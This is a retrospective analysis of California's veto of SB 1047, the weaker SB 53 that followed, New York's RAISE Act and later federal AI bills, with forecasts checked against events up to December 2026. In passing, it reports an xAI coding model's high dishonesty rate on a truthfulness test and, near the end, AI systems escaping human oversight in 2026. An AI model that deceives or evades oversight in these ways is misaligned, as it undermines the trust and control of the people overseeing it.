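But few voters had firm views about this bill. When AIPI (2024) asked in July how state legislators should vote on it, 47 percent said for it, 15 percent said against it, and 38 percent were not sure. That is a reason to doubt Hashim's forecast that the veto would hurt the governor politically. If most voters hardly notice a bill while a few donors care about it intensely, a governor can veto it safely, at least until something goes wrong.

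### How others explained the veto

Many of the bill's supporters agreed with Hashim. Lovely's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, published in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, blamed "a tech industry pressure campaign". The campaigners on Astral Codex Ten also blamed donors, though they thought a16z was only one of several major players and perhaps not the most influential. These writers were on the losing side and read and cited one another, so their agreement adds little evidence.

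Zvi Mowshowitz was more careful about the cause of the veto, listing three possibilities: Newsom worried about the effect on industry, lobbyists persuaded him, or he was thinking of the presidency. Mowshowitz accepted that Newsom might sincerely have believed the bill would do harm, but not that Newsom would have signed a broader one.

Both blogs also looked at the stock market. On September 17, the bill's chances on the prediction market Polymarket fell from 46 to 20 percent, and Mowshowitz saw no reaction in share prices. On the first trading day after the veto, Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5 percent on average, about as much as the Nasdaq index. This is decent evidence against the claim that SB 1047 would have devastated the AI industry, although the day's other news would have hidden a small effect. It is also some evidence against the editorial's description of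 the veto as "a win for tech companies", since investors in the large listed companies apparently did not think those companies had gained much.

On the other side, Andrew Ng opened *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* with "We won!" He argued that the bill made the mistake of regulating a technology instead of its applications, and that it would have raised costs without improving safety. Ng thanked Casado, Li, Marc Andreessen and others for defeating it. Both camps therefore credited the campaign with the result, though Hashim thought donors had gotten their way and Ng thought experts and activists had won an argument. Some opponents had no obvious hold over Newsom. *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary* reports that many startup founders at a party celebrating the veto were genuinely worried about open-source AI.

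Ball thought Newsom was wise to veto a bill that was "biting off more than it could chew". But he feared that rules for each use of AI might replace it and require endless paperwork from ordinary businesses, as one of Newsom's executive orders already did for state contractors using generative AI. Sam Hammond, an economist who also writes about AI policy, took the governor's message at face value and warned that opponents of SB 1047 would "regret not accepting the narrow approach". Ball suspected that Newsom had announced the veto during a San Francisco 49ers football game so that fewer people would notice.

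### Whether Newsom meant what he said

In Transformer's weekly edition of October 4, Hashim wrote that Newsom's complaint that the bill didn't cover smaller models "makes no sense, and is very clearly not why he vetoed the bill". He was probably right. Newsom had earlier said he worried about the bill's "chilling effect", and extending it to small developers would have made any such effect worse. As Wiener complained, Newsom could have asked for a broader bill in time if he wanted one. When he vetoed that year's bill on self-driving trucks, by contrast, he said he had offered several amendments.

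The editorial never addresses Newsom's other objection, that the bill ignored how people would use a model. This was a real position that Ng had argued for before the veto, and it fits the bills Newsom signed that month, which dealt with particular uses such as political deepfakes and digital copies of performers. Hashim did mention the objection in the Transformer weekly, and replied that rules about uses would struggle to prevent catastrophes. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of al-Qaeda modifying a freely available model for terrorism, where a rule for users would not help because al-Qaeda would not obey it. That is a strong argument against Newsom's approach, but he could still have sincerely believed in it.

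The most likely explanation is that Newsom wanted to keep California competitive in AI. At a conference in mid-September, he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce and godfather to Newsom's eldest child, that California dominated AI and that he did not want "to lose that competitiveness". He had admired the industry since the 1990s and had written a book urging governments to adopt its methods. The political scientist Thad Kousser suggested to KQED that Newsom, unable to judge the technical arguments, might have thought a veto was safer when so many people in the industry called the bill dangerous. Pressure from donors could have reinforced these views, but it is impossible to tell how much from the veto alone, since he had reason to veto the bill either way.

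Records of the governor's meetings and of any changes his office requested would help to distinguish between these explanations, and his later conduct already helps. The working group he announced with the veto helped lay the groundwork for SB 53, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, so his promise to keep working on legislation was sincere. But SB 53, which he signed in 2025, again singled out the models that took the most computation to train, the approach he had criticised in his veto message.

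## SB 53 and the look back at the veto

The experts Newsom had promised to consult published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group advised lawmakers to look at marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to that of earlier technologies such as search engines. It wanted developers to disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and recalled that tobacco companies had hidden what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. It also favoured independent evaluations and mandatory incident reports, and suggested protecting whistleblowers even when the company had broken no law.

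Wiener had introduced SB 53 that January, and the Senate had passed an early version 37 to 0. By July he had amended it to carry out the group's recommendations. That month the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added a requirement for yearly third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety policies. The audits would not start until 2030, to give an auditing industry time to grow. The committee also limited the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue.

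The later changes mostly favoured the industry. In September, a second staff analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed them as responses to opponents' concerns. The bill no longer required audits. The revenue threshold for the main duties had risen to $500 million, the maximum penalty had fallen from $10 million to $1 million, and contractors had lost their whistleblower protection. Instead of publishing summaries of the risks from models they used internally, companies would send them to the state confidentially. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047.

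### What changed between the bills

The table compares the final text of SB 1047, from FastDemocracy, with the signed text of SB 53, from AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025).

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million; no revenue test | Models above 10^26 operations; main duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million |
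| Testing | Tests before release; no release if an unreasonable risk remained | Developers publish and follow their own safety framework; no set standard |
| Audits | Yearly, by an outside auditor, from 2026 | None; developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators |
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; attorney general could seek damages | No new liability for harm; existing law still applies |
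| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |

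The two bills also define an incident differently. SB 1047 would have required a developer to report the theft of a model's weights if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 requires a report only once the theft has caused death or injury, or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect. It lets the attorney general seek penalties from a large developer that ignores its own framework even if nothing goes wrong, which SB 1047's final text would not have allowed. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue.

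The revenue test matters most for mid-sized companies. SB 1047 would have fully covered an independent developer with annual revenue of $200 million that spent $150 million on computing power to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Before training, the company would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down. It would also have had to test the model before release and hire an outside auditor every year. A violation that caused harm could have brought penalties of up to $15 million, and a later one up to $45 million.

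Under SB 53, the same company has to publish a short report when it releases the model. The report gives the company's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions, none of which concerns catastrophic risk. The company also has to report critical safety incidents, avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk and not retaliate against whistleblowers on its safety staff. It does not need a safety framework. If it breaches its duties, the attorney general cannot seek SB 53's civil penalty, because the penalty applies only to large developers, but an employee who suffered retaliation could sue.

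This gap is hard to reconcile with Newsom's veto message, in which he complained that SB 1047 overlooked smaller models. His own experts had cautioned against thresholds based on developer size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small firm with an influential model. He signed a bill with such a threshold anyway, which strengthens Hashim's case that the complaint about small models was not the real reason for the veto.

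### Transformer on the second bill

Transformer looked back at the veto in several articles. The longest, *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, by the reporter Celia Ford, appeared in early September 2025, while SB 53 was still before the Assembly. The weekly edition carried a shorter version, *SB 53 might actually pass*. Both called the bill "watered-down".

Ford wrote that Newsom had "buckled under industry pressure" in 2024, repeating the editorial's verdict without new evidence. She also found it ironic that his experts' recommendations "mostly mirrored" the policies he had vetoed, apart from legal liability. The comparison is fair for transparency, incident reports and outside evaluation, but neither the experts' report nor SB 53 contained an equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing unreasonably risky models.

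Her main criticism was that legislators had just removed the audits, which left enforcement "more 'trust' than 'verify'". Catching a company that broke its promises would depend almost entirely on an insider speaking up. The final text makes this worse than she described, because the new protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other staff can still report violations under California's general whistleblower law, but an engineer on another team who sees a danger that breaks no law has weaker protection.

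Transformer reported that the bill would protect independent contractors and other outside collaborators. This was true of the July version, and legislators may not yet have changed it when Ford was writing. But Hashim repeated Ford's description almost word for word on October 3, after Newsom had signed a law without that protection. The error is serious for a publication that pays so much attention to whistleblowers. Committee staff had pointed out that the people left unprotected included auditors and red-teamers, the outside testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses.

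Ford also suggested that published safety policies could help courts decide what counts as reasonable care. This is plausible, since SB 53 leaves existing legal remedies in place. SB 1047 would have directed judges to consider a company's safety protocol, whereas under SB 53 the injured party has to persuade them to. But a company could also defend itself by showing that its rivals' policies were no better, and its lawyers might advise it to promise as little as possible.

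Ford quoted Dean Ball, a critic of SB 1047 who had since worked on AI policy in the White House. Ball was about 75 percent confident that SB 53 would become law by the end of September. Ford was more worried that donors such as Ron Conway might turn Newsom against the bill. Newsom signed it on September 29.

Ford reported that companies were now objecting mostly in private, complaining of needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. The list of registered opponents kept by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection supports her account, as it includes trade groups but no AI developer, and neither a16z nor Y Combinator. In their joint letter, the trade groups do complain about trade secrets and a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error". But they also object that the bill leaves out small developers of dangerous models, an objection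 Ford did not mention.

OpenAI had written to Newsom in August, asking California to treat companies as compliant if they signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Ford called this a free pass. The final law contains a much narrower version of the idea: state officials may accept a federal rule in place of California's incident reporting if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict.

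Hashim gave his own verdict in a short item below the main story in Transformer's October 3 weekly edition, *OpenAI's descent into slop*. He agreed that the law was "hardly burdensome" and that companies had done their best to weaken it, but called it "a meaningful step towards good AI governance" and thought it showed that AI safety advocates could "get things done". The item was much warmer than his editorial on the veto, although the new law did far less than the bill he had defended.

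The same edition reports that Elon Musk's company xAI had released a coding model with a 71.9 percent dishonesty rate on a truthfulness test, above the 50 percent limit in the company's published safety policy. If a large developer broke its safety framework in this way after SB 53 took effect, the attorney general could seek a penalty. But the developer could also raise the limit beforehand, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

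### What the participants learned

On SB 53, Wiener got the early cooperation from Newsom that he had lacked on SB 1047. In *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025), Wiener thanked Newsom's administration for convening the experts and "working with us to refine the legislation". He had also told the Assembly committee that the bill would show that safety "does not stifle success". He seems to have learned to start from recommendations the governor had commissioned, and to give up whatever still kept Newsom from signing.

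Li, Cuéllar and Chayes said that the law "moves us towards" the "trust but verify" principle in their report. The wording was careful, since the legislature had removed the audits from the bill.

Anthropic moved from cautious support for SB 1047 in 2024 to a full endorsement of SB 53. In its letter to the committee, it praised the new bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It also argued that competition might tempt companies to cut back on safety and disclosure, and that a legal minimum would prevent this. The argument is good, but it also suits Anthropic, which would have to change little because it already published a safety policy and detailed reports on its models.

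Hashim (2026) was much less friendly to Anthropic a year later in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, written after Politico published a federal bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. He thought the bill might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model, and that Anthropic's business interests had outweighed its safety concerns.

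Other supporters of SB 53 came to regard disclosure as inadequate. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. The letter (ARI 2026) says that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards, cites that summer's incidents involving AI systems that escaped human oversight, and asks for compulsory independent audits. Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, also signed. It may still have been right to accept the compromise in 2025, because the alternative may have been a second veto.

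### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, but National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) notes that some provisions start later. The state's first summaries of incidents and whistleblower complaints are not due until January 1, 2027. The summaries will be anonymous, and the law exempts the underlying reports from public records requests. Outsiders have therefore had little chance to judge whether companies report what they should.

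California's most prominent action against an AI developer in 2026 was its investigation of OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened it in September after a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He served the company with a subpoena at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) adds that his office was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law.

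Bonta sued OpenAI in November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and of misleading the public. Bonta also called OpenAI a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

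Public nuisance claims are much older than SB 53, and California could have brought this one without either of Wiener's bills. The accusation of deceptive safety claims resembles SB 53's ban on false statements, but general consumer law also forbids deception. The lawsuit is therefore weak evidence that SB 53 works. It fits better with Kohler and Klaus's 2024 point that developers already had legal duties without a special law.

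SB 1047 might still have helped the state act sooner. A cyberattack by an AI system that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage will often fall outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, unless the model also deceives its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. Under SB 1047, a developer could have had to report within 72 hours that a model had acted without a user's request, if that action demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The first outside audits would also have been due in 2026.

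### New York and Congress

New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That version required incident reports within 72 hours and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* covered the lobbying against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after amendments brought it closer to SB 53.

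Meanwhile, Congress repeatedly considered preemption, which would have overridden such laws. A proposed moratorium on state AI regulation failed in 2025. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the preemption clause targeted laws on AI model development, which SB 53 regulates. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could override three state laws on frontier developers.

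*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but "net-negative as written" because of its preemption clause. Obernolte and Trahan kept preemption in the draft's successor, the FRONTIER Act. ARI objected to this in July in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

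By December the proposals had become much tougher. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws.

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
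- The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

Hashim preferred the SAFE AI Act but pointed out that most of its measures would not start for 18 months. None of the three bills has become law.

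### The 2024 forecasts

In his editorial on the veto, Hashim predicted that Republicans would block any federal law in the near term. More than two years later there is still no such law, but some Republicans have backed regulation. One co-wrote the original FRONTIER Act and another supports the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues report that the Trump administration has set frontier developers a deadline of December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors. California's Democrats had removed a requirement for external audits from SB 53.

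Hashim's related claim, that SB 1047 was the only realistic way to regulate AI soon, turned out to be wrong. California passed a narrower law within a year, and New York followed. Ball's proposal to break SB 1047 into smaller pieces was closer to what happened. Hashim was right, however, that a more expansive bill had even less chance of passing in California.

It is still uncertain whether the veto was a missed opportunity "of historic proportions". The best evidence that it was is that AI systems were escaping human control by the summer of 2026, when SB 1047's audits and faster reports would have been in force. Nobody can know whether those measures would have prevented anything. The veto did not end the chance to regulate. By October 2026, Hashim himself said the policy window "feels wide open", and the federal bills that followed went further than SB 1047 in giving the government power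 over releases.

He had also warned that Newsom might have made "a grave miscalculation" with voters. Transformer's poll in December 2026 found that voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown, so the issue could still hurt Newsom if he runs in 2028. But because Newsom vetoed one AI safety bill and signed another, he can present himself as either cautious or friendly to the industry.

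The opponents' forecasts are harder to test. OpenAI had warned that SB 1047 would drive companies out of California, but the bill never took effect, and SB 53 requires too little of companies to show what the stronger bill would have done. OpenAI had also wanted to leave regulation to the federal government, but as of December 2026 Congress had not acted.
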